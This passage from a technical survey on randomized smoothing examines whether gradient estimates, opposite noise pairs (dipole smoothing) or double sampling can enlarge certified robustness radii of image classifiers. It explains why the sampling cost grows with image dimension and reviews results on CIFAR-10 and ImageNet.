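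| Cascade, with further training of the denoiser | chosen per image | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Variance estimator, with further training of the classifier | chosen per image | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

With further training, the variance estimator gives higher certified accuracy than the cascade at every positive radius shown. At radius 0.5 the gain is six percentage points, a relative improvement of 15.6% according to Sun and colleagues. The estimator also certifies some images at radius 2.0, which constant noise with σ = 0.25 or 0.50 cannot do. But constant noise with σ = 0.50 does better at every radius shown up to 1.25, even without further training. The estimator's main benefit is useful accuracy over a wide range of radii. A user who needs only one of the smaller radii would do better with a well-chosen constant σ.

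The ImageNet results, which appear in the earlier table of base classifiers, are similar. At radii up to 1.5, the fully trained system is up to 4.4 percentage points below constant noise at 0.50, but it still certifies some images at radius 2.0. The cascade does better than the variance estimator at radius 2.0 (25.2% against 17.0%) but worse at intermediate radii (41.0% against 48.0% at radius 1.0).

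The shortfall comes partly from poor choices of σ and partly from images for which R_σ is smaller than R_c. Offering more noise levels can make both problems worse. On CIFAR-10, adding σ = 0.75 as a fourth candidate lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.3% to 35.0%. Sun and colleagues suggest that with four levels, the best one is harder to identify and the estimator's choice is harder to certify over a large enough distance.

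## Why does using the gradient cost more samples on larger images?

A certificate can also keep σ fixed and use more information from the noisy copies. The gradient ∇p of the top-class probability p is a vector with d entries that gives the direction and rate of p's steepest rise. If p is nearly level around x, the nearest change of class must be further away than the ordinary formula guarantees. Levine and colleagues derived the largest radius that p and ∇p together can guarantee, and Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) independently reached the same result in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. Levine's group calls this a second-order certificate, while Mohapatra's group calls it first-order because they count p alone as order zero.

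The certificate needs the length of the gradient, which has to come from yes-or-no votes. The number of votes required grows with d.

### The worst case becomes a slab

Let f(x + ε) be 1 if the base classifier returns the winning class on a noisy copy and 0 otherwise, so that p is the average of f. Let φ(z) be the height of the standard bell curve at z. Levine and colleagues proved that at any point x′ at distance t from x, the probability of the winning class is at least

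Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p) − t/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − t/σ),

where a is the solution of

φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p)) − φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) = σ‖∇p‖₂.

The certified radius is the distance t at which the first expression falls to 1/2.

The proof extends the one for the ordinary formula, again reducing the problem to a function h(z) on a line, where z is the position along the axis from x to x′. The average of h must still be p, but the average of z × h(z) is now fixed too, because it equals σ² times the slope of p along that axis. Under these two conditions, the worst h equals 1 wherever the ratio of the two bell curves lies below a certain straight line, and 0 elsewhere. The ratio is an exponential function of z, which always bends upwards, so it can lie below a straight line on only one interval.

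In the full space of images, this interval is a slab between two parallel planes. The worst-case base classifier returns the winning class inside the slab and another class outside it. The number a is the share of the noise that falls beyond the plane farther from x′.

For a given p, the gradient's length is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. At that length, a = 0, the second plane disappears, and the worst case is the half-space with the ordinary radius. A shorter gradient rules out the half-space, because some of the wrong answers must lie on the opposite side of x, where they don't help the attacker. When the gradient is zero, the slab is centred on x. Only the gradient's length matters for the Euclidean radius, because an attacker can move directly against the gradient.

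If the hummingbird image has p = 0.8 at σ = 0.5, its gradient can be at most 0.56 long. A gradient of that length gives the ordinary radius of 0.42, one half as long gives 0.51, and a zero gradient gives 0.63.

### How much the radius can grow

A zero gradient gives this certificate its largest possible gain. The table shows the exact radii, with no sampling error.

| p | Ordinary radius | Radius with zero gradient |
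|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.03σ | 0.22σ |
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.70 | 0.52σ | 0.98σ |
| 0.80 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 3.89σ |

Using the gradient increases the radius by at most about 0.46σ. The gradient can be zero even when the wrong answers lie in just two equal regions on opposite sides of x, and the attacker can then move towards one of them. The radius is therefore close to the ordinary radius for a classifier with half as many wrong answers. At p = 0.6, a zero gradient gives a radius of 0.68σ, somewhat less than the ordinary radius of 0.84σ at p = 0.8, because the region on the far side still contributes a few wrong answers.

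When p is close to 1, halving the probability of a wrong answer adds little to the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, halving the upper bound on that probability would raise the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.98σ, the same gain as doubling the number of copies.

The formula is tight, so p and the length of the gradient alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Levine and colleagues describe this as a fundamental negative result. They illustrated it on a two-dimensional spiral dataset with two classes, using 100 million copies. The ordinary certified regions of the two classes already nearly touched in many places, which left little room for improvement. The visible gains were for points with the other class on several sides, especially those near the middle of their own region, where p is near a peak and its gradient is small.

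### Finding the gradient from votes

The base classifier returns only a class, but the smoothed probability still has a gradient. Write p(x) as the sum of f(y) over all points y, weighted by the height of a bell curve centred at x. Moving x changes the weights and leaves f(y) alone. The rate of change of the weight at y is (y − x)/σ² times the weight itself, and y − x is the noise ε, so

∇p(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ²,

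where E is the average over the noise. In practice, one adds up the noise vectors of all copies that received the winning class and divides by σ² times the number of copies. If the winning class is equally common in every direction, these vectors cancel. If it is more common on one side, their average points that way.

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients, cannot estimate ∇p by averaging the base classifier's gradients over the noisy copies if the classifier outputs hard labels. With hard labels, f is 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary between classes, where it does not exist. All the change in p comes from these boundaries, which the samples almost never hit.

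Replacing the labels with the network's continuous scores does not solve the problem. Levine and colleagues consider a score whose slope in some direction is 2n on a fraction 1/(2n) of the noisy copies and zero on the rest. The average slope is 1, but a sample of n copies misses the steep part about 61% of the time and then gives an estimate of zero. A reliable bound requires a known limit on how steep the network can be, and the known limits for ordinary deep networks are very large.

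Estimating each entry of E[ε f(x + ε)] separately avoids backpropagation, but every entry contains some sampling noise, and the squares of these d errors add up in the vector's squared length. On ImageNet with 100,000 copies and p = 0.8, the estimated squared length would be about 1.2σ² even if the true gradient were zero. For any classifier, the true squared length is at most σ²/(2π), or about 0.16σ². Bounding each entry separately also means dividing the failure probability among d bounds, which makes each bound wider.

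### Separate pairs and linear growth

Levine and colleagues instead estimate the squared length directly. Take two independent noise vectors ε and ε′. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

σ⁴‖∇p‖² = E[ε f(x + ε)] · E[ε′ f(x + ε′)] = E[(ε · ε′) f(x + ε) f(x + ε′)].

Each pair of copies contributes the dot product of its noise vectors if the classifier assigns both copies the winning class, and zero otherwise. The errors can now be positive or negative, so they cancel on average instead of accumulating.

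The drawback is that the dot product of two noise vectors varies widely. It is a sum of d random products, each with a standard deviation of σ², so its standard deviation is σ²√d. On ImageNet this is 388σ², while the quantity being estimated is at most 0.16σ². Averaging m pairs divides the error by √m, so m must grow in proportion to d to keep the same accuracy.

The formal bound follows in four steps, using averages of exponentials to control rare large values:

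1. For one coordinate, the average of exp(λεᵢε′ᵢ) is 1/√(1 − λ²σ⁴). This is at most exp(λ²σ⁴) when λ²σ⁴ is no more than 1/2.
2. The d coordinates are independent, so the averages multiply to give at most exp(dλ²σ⁴) for the whole dot product.
3. Multiplying by the two votes and subtracting the mean raises the bound to at most exp(4dλ²σ⁴), over half the range of λ.
4. For an average of m pairs, the best choice of λ shows that the estimate falls short of the true value by e or more with probability at most exp(−me²/(16dσ⁴)).

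Setting this probability equal to η, the failure probability allowed for the gradient, gives

e = 4σ²√(d ln(1/η)/m).

A different expression applies when there are extremely few pairs. Adding e to the estimate gives an upper bound on σ⁴‖∇p‖² that fails with probability at most η. The certificate needs an upper bound because a longer gradient means a smaller radius. The paper describes the required bound as a lower bound in one sentence, but this must be a mistake, since the theorem and the appendix both give upper bounds on the gradient's length.

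Suppose we want e to be 0.016σ², a tenth of the largest possible value, with η = 0.001. The formula then requires about 440,000 × d pairs. This is 21 million pairs for an image with 49 values, 1.3 billion for CIFAR-10 and 66 billion for ImageNet. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' 2019 experiments, one ImageNet image would take more than four years.

This example uses p = 1/2, which is the most favourable value because the gradient can be longest there. At p = 0.99, the gradient's largest possible squared length is 224 times smaller, and measuring it to within a tenth of its value would take about 50,000 times as many pairs.

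### The experiment on 49-pixel images

Because using the gradient takes more samples on larger images, Levine and colleagues tested the certificate on MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with σ = 0.25 and between 100,000 and 100 million copies per image. When both methods used the same number of copies, the certificate clearly improved on ordinary smoothing only at 10 million copies or more.

This threshold follows from the error formula. For η = 0.0005, the table gives the error in the squared length as a multiple of the largest possible value. A value above 1 means the estimate cannot shorten the gradient.

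| Copies | 7 by 7 MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 17 | 120 |
| 1 million | 0.69 | 5.4 | 38 |
| 10 million | 0.22 | 1.7 | 12 |
| 100 million | 0.07 | 0.54 | 3.8 |

In a further test, they used principal component analysis to reduce each digit to ten numbers. The certificate then gave a slight benefit at 1 million copies, where the formula gives an error of 0.31. The gains were also smaller at σ = 0.12 than at σ = 0.25. With less noise, p is usually closer to 1, where the gradient helps less.

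With too few copies, the second-order certificate can be worse than the ordinary one. The same copies can be used to estimate both p and the gradient, but each bound may use only half of the failure probability α, which slightly lowers the bound on p. If all 100,000 copies agree, for example, the certified radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. When the error in the gradient is too large to rule out the half-space, this loss is the only effect. The loss is under 1% in this example, but some of the gains from using the gradient are also under 1%.

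Using gradients for several classes would multiply the number of samples needed. The ordinary certificate can compare the top class with the runner-up alone. With gradients, the probability of a third class could rise faster than the runner-up's and overtake the top class's at a smaller perturbation, so every class would need its own estimate.

### Reusing the copies

Much of this cost comes from using each copy in only one pair. Mohapatra and colleagues proposed an estimator that combines the copies more efficiently:

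1. Multiply each noise vector by +1/2 if its copy received the winning class and by −1/2 if not. The average of the resulting vectors is still σ²∇p, because the noise itself averages to zero.
2. Divide the n copies into two batches and average the vectors in each batch.
3. Take the dot product of the two averages.

With two equal batches, this single dot product is the same as averaging over all n²/4 pairs that take one copy from each batch. The pairs overlap, but when the gradient is small their errors are almost uncorrelated, so they average out nearly as well as independent ones. The part of the error that depends on dimension is then

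e ≈ 1.46σ²√(d ln(2/η))/n.

The error now falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so n only needs to grow as √d. Another part of the error does not depend on d, and in the cases below it is smaller than the part that does. The table gives the number of copies at which the dimension-dependent part falls to a tenth of the largest possible squared length, with η = 0.001.

| Dataset | d | Separate pairs | Two batches |
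|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.7 billion | 14,000 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 131 billion | 98,000 |

On ImageNet, reusing the copies cuts the number needed more than a millionfold, to about as many as an ordinary certificate uses. The second part of the error raises the bound only from 10% to about 12% of the largest possible value when the gradient is zero.

The 7 by 7 experiment therefore makes using the gradient on small images look harder than it is. The formal bound for two batches doesn't apply to these images, because at this failure probability it requires at least 122 input values and they have only 49. But even the plain average of the vectors in step 1 would work, since with 100,000 copies its typical error would be about 3% of the longest possible gradient.

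### Why √d is a limit for independent copies

Computer scientists had already studied the same quantity in property testing, where an algorithm tries to decide from a few queries whether an unknown function has some property or is far from having it. In *Testing Halfspaces*, Matulef, O’Donnell and colleagues (2009) studied how to test whether a function is a half-space, which has the longest gradient possible for its p. As Chen, De and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces*, a function can come close to that length only if it is close to a half-space. Measuring the gradient therefore amounts to testing how close the base classifier is to a half-space around x.

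In *Active Property Testing* (2011), Balcan, Blais and colleagues found the same difference between the two ways of sampling. Using separate pairs of random points takes a number of samples proportional to d, which is no better than learning the half-space. Using every pair of points in one sample reduces this to about √d, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no method can test whether a function is a half-space from substantially fewer than √d random points. An accurate estimate of p and the gradient's length would provide such a test, so the √d growth of the two-batch estimator is close to the best possible for independent copies.

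Balcan and colleagues showed that drawing a huge number of noisy copies and classifying only the most informative cannot remove the dependence on dimension either. Generating noise takes little computation compared with running a network, but if the pool of random points grows only as a power of d, a test must still classify at least about d^(1/3) of them.

Choosing the query points freely can remove the dependence on d, as it does for Matulef and colleagues. One way to do this is to add noise ε to one copy of the image and cε + √(1 − c²)ε′ to a second, where ε′ is fresh noise and c is a small number such as 0.1. The two noisy copies are then slightly correlated. The probability that both receive the winning class is p² + cσ²‖∇p‖², plus further terms that are never negative and total at most c²/4. Subtracting p² and dividing by c gives an upper bound on σ²‖∇p‖². At c = 0.1, this bound is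 too high by at most 0.025, compared with a largest possible value of 0.16 for σ²‖∇p‖². The bound can be estimated just by counting votes, so the number of samples needed does not depend on d. Dipole smoothing, which samples noise in opposite pairs, also uses related copies.

### Results on full-size images

Mohapatra and colleagues applied their certificate to the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, using 200,000 copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. They used the same number of copies for the ordinary certificate. At the 2019 speed, processing 1.25 million copies of an ImageNet image takes about 23 minutes.

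On both datasets the Euclidean radii improved only marginally, mostly for images with small radii. This is partly because even a zero gradient gives a limited gain, and the rest is due to sampling error. With 1.25 million noisy copies of each ImageNet image, the error in the squared length is about 0.0013σ². For p above about 0.98, the longest possible gradient has a squared length of around that size, so the estimate can no longer rule out the half-space. Mohapatra and colleagues also calculated the radii for larger samples by keeping the observed averages and narrowing the error bounds as if they had drawn up to 6.4 million copies. The gains extended to larger radii, but not to the largest.

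The gradient was much more useful against other kinds of attack. When the gradient is known, the certified region is no longer a ball, because it extends least directly against the gradient and further in every other direction. In the extreme case of a base classifier with a single flat boundary, the gradient has its maximum length and identifies the boundary exactly. The certificate then covers the whole half-space on the correct side, although the Euclidean radius does not improve.

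Using the gradient helps against attacks that cannot freely change the image in the direction opposite the gradient. Certified accuracy rose substantially for attacks restricted to an image's red values and for attacks measured by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. For the ℓ1 norm, the worst attack changes a single value, so the certificate needs only the gradient's Euclidean length and its largest entry. Bounding the largest entry depends on d only logarithmically. These ℓ1 radii were still smaller than those from uniform noise, but uniform noise gives poor Euclidean radii.

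### Why the maximum norm still needs linear sampling

The worst maximum-norm attack moves each value against the sign of its gradient entry. The certificate therefore depends on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, ‖∇p‖₁.

The sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries is the largest total you can get by choosing a plus or minus sign for each entry. There are 2^d patterns of signs, and a valid bound must hold for all of them. Dividing the failure probability η among the patterns replaces ln(1/η) with roughly d ln 2, which makes the error in the sum proportional to d/√n for n samples. The sum is at most √d times the gradient's Euclidean length, so the relative error is proportional to √(d/n), and n must grow in proportion to d to keep that error constant.

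The formula of Mohapatra and colleagues requires about 530 copies per input value to reduce the error to a tenth of the largest possible sum. That is 1.6 million copies for a CIFAR-10 image and 80 million for an ImageNet image, which would take about a day at the 2019 speed. Mohapatra and colleagues obtained small improvements on CIFAR-10 with 4 million copies, but they judged the method impractical in general and continued to divide the Euclidean radius by √d.

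Even a perfect estimate of the gradient might not help much. If the gradient's entries followed a bell curve, the worst sign pattern would point only 37 degrees away from the worst Euclidean direction, so for a base classifier with a flat boundary, the maximum-norm radius would be 25% larger than the ordinary one. The gain could be much greater if the gradient were concentrated in a few pixels.

Estimating every entry of the gradient would give all these quantities at once. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that this takes 10 billion noisy copies of the image for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet, but the number depends heavily on the accuracy required. If a typical error one-tenth as long as the longest possible gradient is acceptable, about 160 copies per entry are enough, or 480,000 on CIFAR-10 and 24 million on ImageNet. In either case, the number of copies grows linearly with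 d.

### Would all the derivatives together escape the limits?

The gradient is the first of infinitely many derivatives that a certificate could use. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a probability smoothed with Gaussian noise equals its Taylor series everywhere, where the series is built from the derivatives at a single point. Knowing every derivative at x exactly would therefore be enough to calculate p at every other image and find exactly where p falls below 1/2. They conclude that the impossibility theorems for the maximum norm cannot extend to certificates that use higher derivatives.

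The conclusion is correct for exact and complete knowledge, but knowing the first derivative is often not enough to escape the limit. For example, a base classifier might return the winning class only when the average brightness of the noisy image lies within a band centred on the brightness of x. This region is a slab perpendicular to a diagonal of the cube of permitted attacks, and the gradient of the smoothed probability at x is zero. A certificate based only on p and the zero gradient must hold for this classifier, so its maximum-norm radius is less than σΦ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)/√d. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, using the gradient raises the limit only from 0.76 to 0.85 brightness levels.

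The second derivatives would reveal the brightness band, because p curves sharply downwards along that diagonal. But p has 4.7 million distinct second derivatives on CIFAR-10 and 11.3 billion on ImageNet, where it also has about 570 trillion distinct third derivatives.

A certificate must bound these derivatives in every direction, even though it need not list them all, and doing this by direct sampling takes many samples. The usual estimate of the k-th derivative in some direction weights each vote by a polynomial of degree k in the position of its noise along that direction. In most directions the position is about σ, but in the direction of a copy's own noise vector it is about σ√d, so that copy alone contributes an error of order d^(k/2)/n to the average. To keep this error small, n must be at least of order d^(k/2). On ImageNet this means 58 million copies for third derivatives, 23 billion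 for fourth and 9 trillion for fifth.

Larger distances require more orders of derivatives. At a distance of tσ, the k-th term of the series can be as large as tᵏ/(2√(k!)). Guaranteeing that the omitted terms change p by less than 0.01 takes seven orders at a distance of σ and about 30 at 3σ. By the same estimate, the seventh order alone would require about 10¹⁸ copies on ImageNet.

If the direction is known, one can estimate p at a particular point x′ without any of this, by multiplying each vote at x by the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at that noisy copy and averaging the results. The variance of the weighted votes at a distance of tσ is at most exp(t²), which is 55 at 2σ and about 8,100 at 3σ, whatever the size of the image. But an attacker can choose any direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and a certificate has to cover the worst one, which is not known in advance.

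## Can extra information be sampled at a cost that does not depend on dimension?

Measuring the gradient takes more samples on larger images because the estimate multiplies each vote by a noise vector with d entries. A probability requires only a count of yes-or-no outcomes, and the Clopper–Pearson bound on it is the same for 49 input values as for 150,528. Two methods therefore measure other probabilities alongside p. Dipole smoothing counts how often the base classifier is right on both of two opposite noisy copies, and double sampling counts votes under a second noise distribution.

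### Opposite pairs

Levine and colleagues proposed dipole smoothing alongside their gradient certificate. For every noisy copy x + ε, the procedure also classifies the opposite copy x − ε. The certificate uses two probabilities:

- C^S is the probability that both copies receive the winning class.
- C^N is the probability that x + ε receives it and x − ε does not.

Their sum is p. At any point x′ at distance t from x, the probability of the winning class is at least

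Φ(Φ⁻¹(C^N) − t/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + C^S)/2) − t/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − C^S)/2) − t/σ),

and the certified radius is the distance at which this falls to 1/2.

An attacker moves the image x in one direction, and the base classifier's errors help the attacker only if they lie on that side of x. Two opposite noisy copies, x + ε and x − ε, lie on opposite sides of any plane through x, so if the base classifier is wrong on both, only one of the errors can help the attacker.

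The proof divides the copies that receive the winning class into two groups, according to whether the opposite copy receives it too. As in the ordinary proof, it reduces each group to a function on the line from x to x′ and finds the arrangement that contributes least at x′. For copies whose opposite does not receive the winning class, this is a half-space on the side away from x′. The other group is symmetric around x, so each piece at position z has an equal piece at −z. The combined weight of the two pieces at x′ is proportional to cosh(tz/σ²), which is smallest at z = 0 and grows in both directions, so a slab centred on x contributes least. The slab and the half-space do not overlap, so one base classifier can contain both, and the bound is tight.

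The table gives exact radii for p = 0.8, where one copy in five is wrong.

| Share of wrong copies whose opposite is also wrong | C^S | C^N | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.84σ |
| 20% (pairs arise by chance) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.90σ |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.01σ |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 1.27σ |

The radius is the ordinary one if errors never come in opposite pairs. If they always do, the worst case is the same centred slab as for a zero gradient, so the radius is also the same as for a zero gradient. The gain over the ordinary radius is therefore at most about 0.46σ in any dimension.

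Between these extremes, neither the gradient certificate nor dipole smoothing is always better. Suppose that p = 0.8 and the wrong answers lie in three narrow wedges 120 degrees apart. The wedges balance, so the gradient is zero and the gradient certificate gives a radius of 1.27σ. No two wedges are opposite each other, so dipole smoothing gives only 0.84σ. For the worst-case classifier in the 50% row, however, dipole smoothing gives 1.01σ and the gradient certificate gives 0.96σ.

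### The price of pairing, and the results

The sampling error of C^S and C^N does not depend on d, because each pair contributes only its two votes. But n copies make only n/2 independent pairs, and the procedure has to bound two probabilities, using half of the failure probability α for each.

Halving the sample has little effect on the largest certifiable radius. If all 100,000 copies agree at α = 0.001, the 50,000 pairs imply that at most about one pair in 6,600 contains an error. At most half of that probability can lie on the attacker's side, which cancels the effect of the smaller sample. The only remaining loss comes from splitting α, which lowers the largest certifiable radius by less than 1%, as with the gradient certificate.

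When p = 0.8 and errors pair up only by chance, 100,000 copies certify a radius of about 0.88σ, compared with 0.83σ for the ordinary certificate. At p = 0.99, chance pairs are so rare that the two certificates are about equal, and the radius improves only if errors pair up more often than they would by chance.

Levine and colleagues tested the method at σ = 0.25 on 500 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 copies per image, and on 100 images from each with 1 million. The improvements were modest. Many images already gained at 100,000 copies, but the gains were clearest at 1 million. Images with small radii gained most, while those with the largest radii, where every copy was classified correctly, usually lost less than 1%. The two methods used separate random samples, which adds some noise to the comparison, especially at 100,000 copies.

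The noise level also mattered. On CIFAR-10, dipole smoothing helped with 100,000 copies at every σ from 0.25 to 1.00. With the same number of copies on the 7 by 7 MNIST digits, it did worse than ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.50, probably because many images had p close to 1/2, where a small loss of precision matters most. Rounding caused an apparent loss on ImageNet at σ = 0.50. The software recorded radii to three significant figures, so unanimous images had a radius of 1.89 with dipole smoothing and 1.91 with ordinary smoothing, a loss of just over 1%. At σ = 0.25, the recorded radii for the same images were 0.947 and 0.953, a loss of 0.6%.

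### A second noise distribution

Opposite pairs show whether errors lie on both sides of x, but not how far away they are. Suppose a base classifier is right everywhere inside a large ball around x and wrong everywhere outside it. Its errors always come in opposite pairs, so dipole smoothing gives the largest possible gain in radius, which is less than half a σ.

Linyi Li, Jiawei Zhang and colleagues (2022) use distance instead. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* leaves the smoothed classifier unchanged, with its noise drawn from a distribution P, and also counts the votes under a second distribution Q. The winning class has probability p under P and p₂ under Q. Q is used only to prove the radius, so it can differ from image to image without the problems that arise when the smoothing noise itself varies.

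In one version, Q is P restricted to noise vectors of length at most T. The two probabilities then determine how often the base classifier is right inside the ball of radius T and how often it is right outside.

To test a perturbation δ, the certificate solves a constrained problem. Among all functions f with values between 0 and 1 that average p under P and p₂ under Q, it finds the one with the smallest average when δ shifts the noise from P. Let P(z) and Q(z) be the heights of the two densities at z. The worst function equals 1 where

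P(z − δ) < λ₁P(z) + λ₂Q(z)

and 0 elsewhere, with the numbers λ₁ and λ₂ chosen so that both averages come out right. Without the last term, this is the ordinary comparison of two densities. When Q is the restricted version of P, the worst base classifier makes the same comparison with one threshold inside the ball and another outside. If the smallest average is above 1/2, the perturbation cannot change the answer.

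All the distributions look the same in every direction, so the problem reduces to integrals over the length of the noise. A computer finds λ₁ and λ₂ by repeated halving, then finds the largest safe radius the same way. On ImageNet this took Li and colleagues about 3 seconds per image, on top of about 200 seconds to classify the copies. The search time grows only with the logarithm of d.

At a fixed p, more correct answers inside the ball mean more errors outside, so a higher p₂ can reduce the radius. The radius equals the ordinary one when p₂ has the value that the ordinary worst-case classifier would produce, and it grows as p₂ moves away from that value in either direction. The procedure therefore needs both upper and lower confidence bounds, and it uses the pair of values within them that gives the smallest radius.

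In principle, one extra number can be enough for a perfect certificate. With two classes, suppose Q covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns the winning class. Then p₂ = 1 and the share of P in that region equals p. These two facts together identify the region completely. Ettedgui and colleagues needed a grid with exponentially many cells for a similar result. But choosing this Q requires already knowing the region, which nobody does for a neural network.

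### Growth with the square root of the dimension

Li and colleagues proved that the Euclidean radius can grow as √d if the noise and the base classifier both meet certain conditions.

The noise has a density proportional to

‖ε‖₂^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖₂²/(2τ²)), with τ² = σ²d/(d − 2k).

This is a generalised Gaussian distribution, different from the family of that name that Kumar and colleagues studied. The choice of τ keeps the average squared length at dσ², and k = 0 gives ordinary Gaussian noise. The theorem requires m = d/2 − k to be positive and at most 15, so k is very close to d/2. The squared length has a relative standard deviation of 1/√m. For m = 4, the value used on ImageNet, this is 50%, compared with 0.36% for ordinary noise. Each noisy copy of the image looks roughly as if it had Gaussian noise with its own noise level. With m = 4 and σ = 0.5, 90% of these levels lie between 0.29 and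 0.70.

This spread makes a second distribution informative. With ordinary noise, samples at σ and at 0.8σ lie in two thin shells that barely overlap on a large image, so votes in one shell give almost no information about the other.

The base classifier satisfies a condition called concentration if it returns the correct class on every copy within distance T of x, except on a set of zero volume. T is set so that a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise at level σ, say half, has length at most T. On large images, T is close to σ√d for any fixed share.

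Under these conditions, for large enough d, double sampling with Q restricted to length T certifies a Euclidean radius of at least

0.02σ√d.

The proof assumes that the base classifier is wrong everywhere outside the ball, then asks how far x can move before half of its noisy copies leave it:

1. In high dimension, random noise is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. A perturbation of length r and noise of length ℓ therefore combine to a length of about √(ℓ² + r²).
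2. A copy stays inside the ball if ℓ² is at most T² − r², where T² is about dσ².
3. The squared length ℓ² averages dσ², but occasional very long vectors pull the average up, so the median is lower. At m = 4, the median is about 0.918dσ².
4. More than half of the copies therefore stay inside until r² reaches about 0.082dσ², which gives r ≈ 0.29σ√d.

The constant 0.02 in the theorem is smaller because it covers every m up to 15 and leaves a wide margin. For ImageNet, this constant gives 7.8σ, twice the largest radius the ordinary certificate can reach with 100,000 copies. The proof requires d to be at least 25,000, so it applies to ImageNet but not to CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

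Ordinary Gaussian noise cannot make the certified radius grow as √d. Its squared length is almost constant, so moving x by any fixed fraction of σ√d pushes nearly every noisy copy out of the ball. Li and colleagues proved that if the base classifier is right only inside the ball, then for any c above zero, no method can certify a radius of c√d on large enough images, because the smoothed classifier's answer changes within that radius. At a fixed p, the distance at which it changes grows only as d^(1/4).

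In the usual formula, a larger radius at the same σ requires a higher p. Li and colleagues compared p at σ = 0.50 on 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from TinyImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The distributions of p were very similar. But TinyImageNet has only 200 classes, so ImageNet's larger number of classes may have hidden a benefit of higher resolution.

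### What this would mean for the maximum norm

A Euclidean radius of 0.02σ√d converts to a maximum-norm radius of 0.02σ on an image of any size, because the conversion divides by √d. At σ = 0.5, this allows every value to change by up to 2.6 brightness levels. The ordinary certificate with 100,000 copies reaches at most 1.25 levels on ImageNet and shrinks further on larger images. No certified Euclidean radius could grow faster than √d, since two images with values between 0 and 1 are never more than √d apart.

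The impossibility theorems still hold. They apply to certificates based only on class probabilities under one noise distribution, which must therefore allow for the brightness detector. Concentration excludes that classifier. When p = 0.99, its flat boundary passes only a few σ from x, while the ball extends to 388σ on ImageNet. The boundary cuts off part of the ball, so p₂ is below 1 and double sampling correctly gives the brightness detector a small radius.

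### Can sampling confirm the assumption?

The theorem assumes that p and p₂ are known exactly. With a finite sample, a flat cut through the ball, like the one in Wu and colleagues' bound, limits the radius again.

Even if all 50,000 copies drawn from Q receive the winning class, they cannot rule out an error rate of one in 6,600 inside the ball at a failure probability of 0.0005. A hyperplane at a distance of 3.6σ from x cuts off at most about that share of Q, so the base classifier could be wrong everywhere beyond the hyperplane and everywhere outside the ball. The smoothed answer would then change as soon as x moved past the hyperplane.

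In this case, the radius cannot exceed about 3.6σ, however large the image, which is the ordinary sampling limit in another form. To certify a radius of 0.02σ√d, the number of copies must grow roughly as exp(0.0002d). On ImageNet this is more than 10¹⁵ copies, even if the classifier labels every one correctly. Measuring p₂ to a given accuracy takes the same number of samples at any dimension, but for the radius to grow with √d, the measurement error must shrink exponentially with d.

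Simulations by Li and colleagues show the same effect. Even when the classifier labeled every sampled copy correctly, allowing for sampling error quickly suppressed the √d growth. The radii were still larger than the ordinary ones, and the gap widened with larger samples.

The paper also simulates base classifiers whose error rate inside the ball is exp(−d^a), for a between 0.1 and 0.5. (It describes exp(−d^a) as the probability of being right, but this must be a slip, since the classifier would then be wrong almost everywhere in the ball.) The radius grew approximately as d^(a/1.18). This rate cannot continue indefinitely, because the flat cut limits the radius to about 1.4σd^(a/2).

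To test whether real networks satisfy the assumption, Li and colleagues took an ImageNet network that Salman and colleagues had trained for σ = 0.5. They picked 100 test images and kept the 89 that the network classified correctly without noise. They drew 1,000 random perturbations around each image, at distances in steps of 10, and counted how many the network classified correctly. For most images, the network was right almost every time up to some distance and wrong almost every time beyond it.

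The test supports the picture of a ball, but it cannot distinguish an error rate of zero from a rate of one in several hundred. By the flat-cut argument, 1,000 correct answers support a radius of at most about 2.5σ at α = 0.001.

The strict assumption also cannot hold for many images at once. If two images of different classes both satisfy it, their balls cannot overlap, because the base classifier would have to return both classes in the overlap. The images must therefore be at least about 2σ√d apart. At σ = 0.5, this is the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one, so essentially no two photographs of different classes could both satisfy the assumption. At σ = 0.25, the values of the two images would have to differ by half the full brightness range in root mean square.

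An approximate version could still hold, because the overlap contains only an exponentially small share of either image's noise. If the error rate inside the ball is that small, the smoothed classifier may well be robust at distances of order √d, but counting votes under Q could not prove this with any practical number of copies.

Shu and colleagues later replaced the square in the exponential of the noise density with another power η. For η below 2, they proved a bound that they note still grows essentially as √d. Its d^(1/η) form looks faster, but the bound also contains a scale parameter that depends on d. Their concentration assumption is slightly weaker than the original, but the base classifier must still be right throughout a large region. *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) is a reproduction study that uses the original group's main code.

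### Measured gains

Li and colleagues compared the two certificates on 1,000 test images from each dataset, with 100,000 copies per image and α = 0.001. The ordinary certificate used all the copies to estimate p. Double sampling used half for p and half for p₂, with a failure probability of 0.0005 each. On ImageNet, if all copies in the first half received the same label, the procedure used the second half to estimate p as well, since a better bound on p then helped more than an estimate of p₂.

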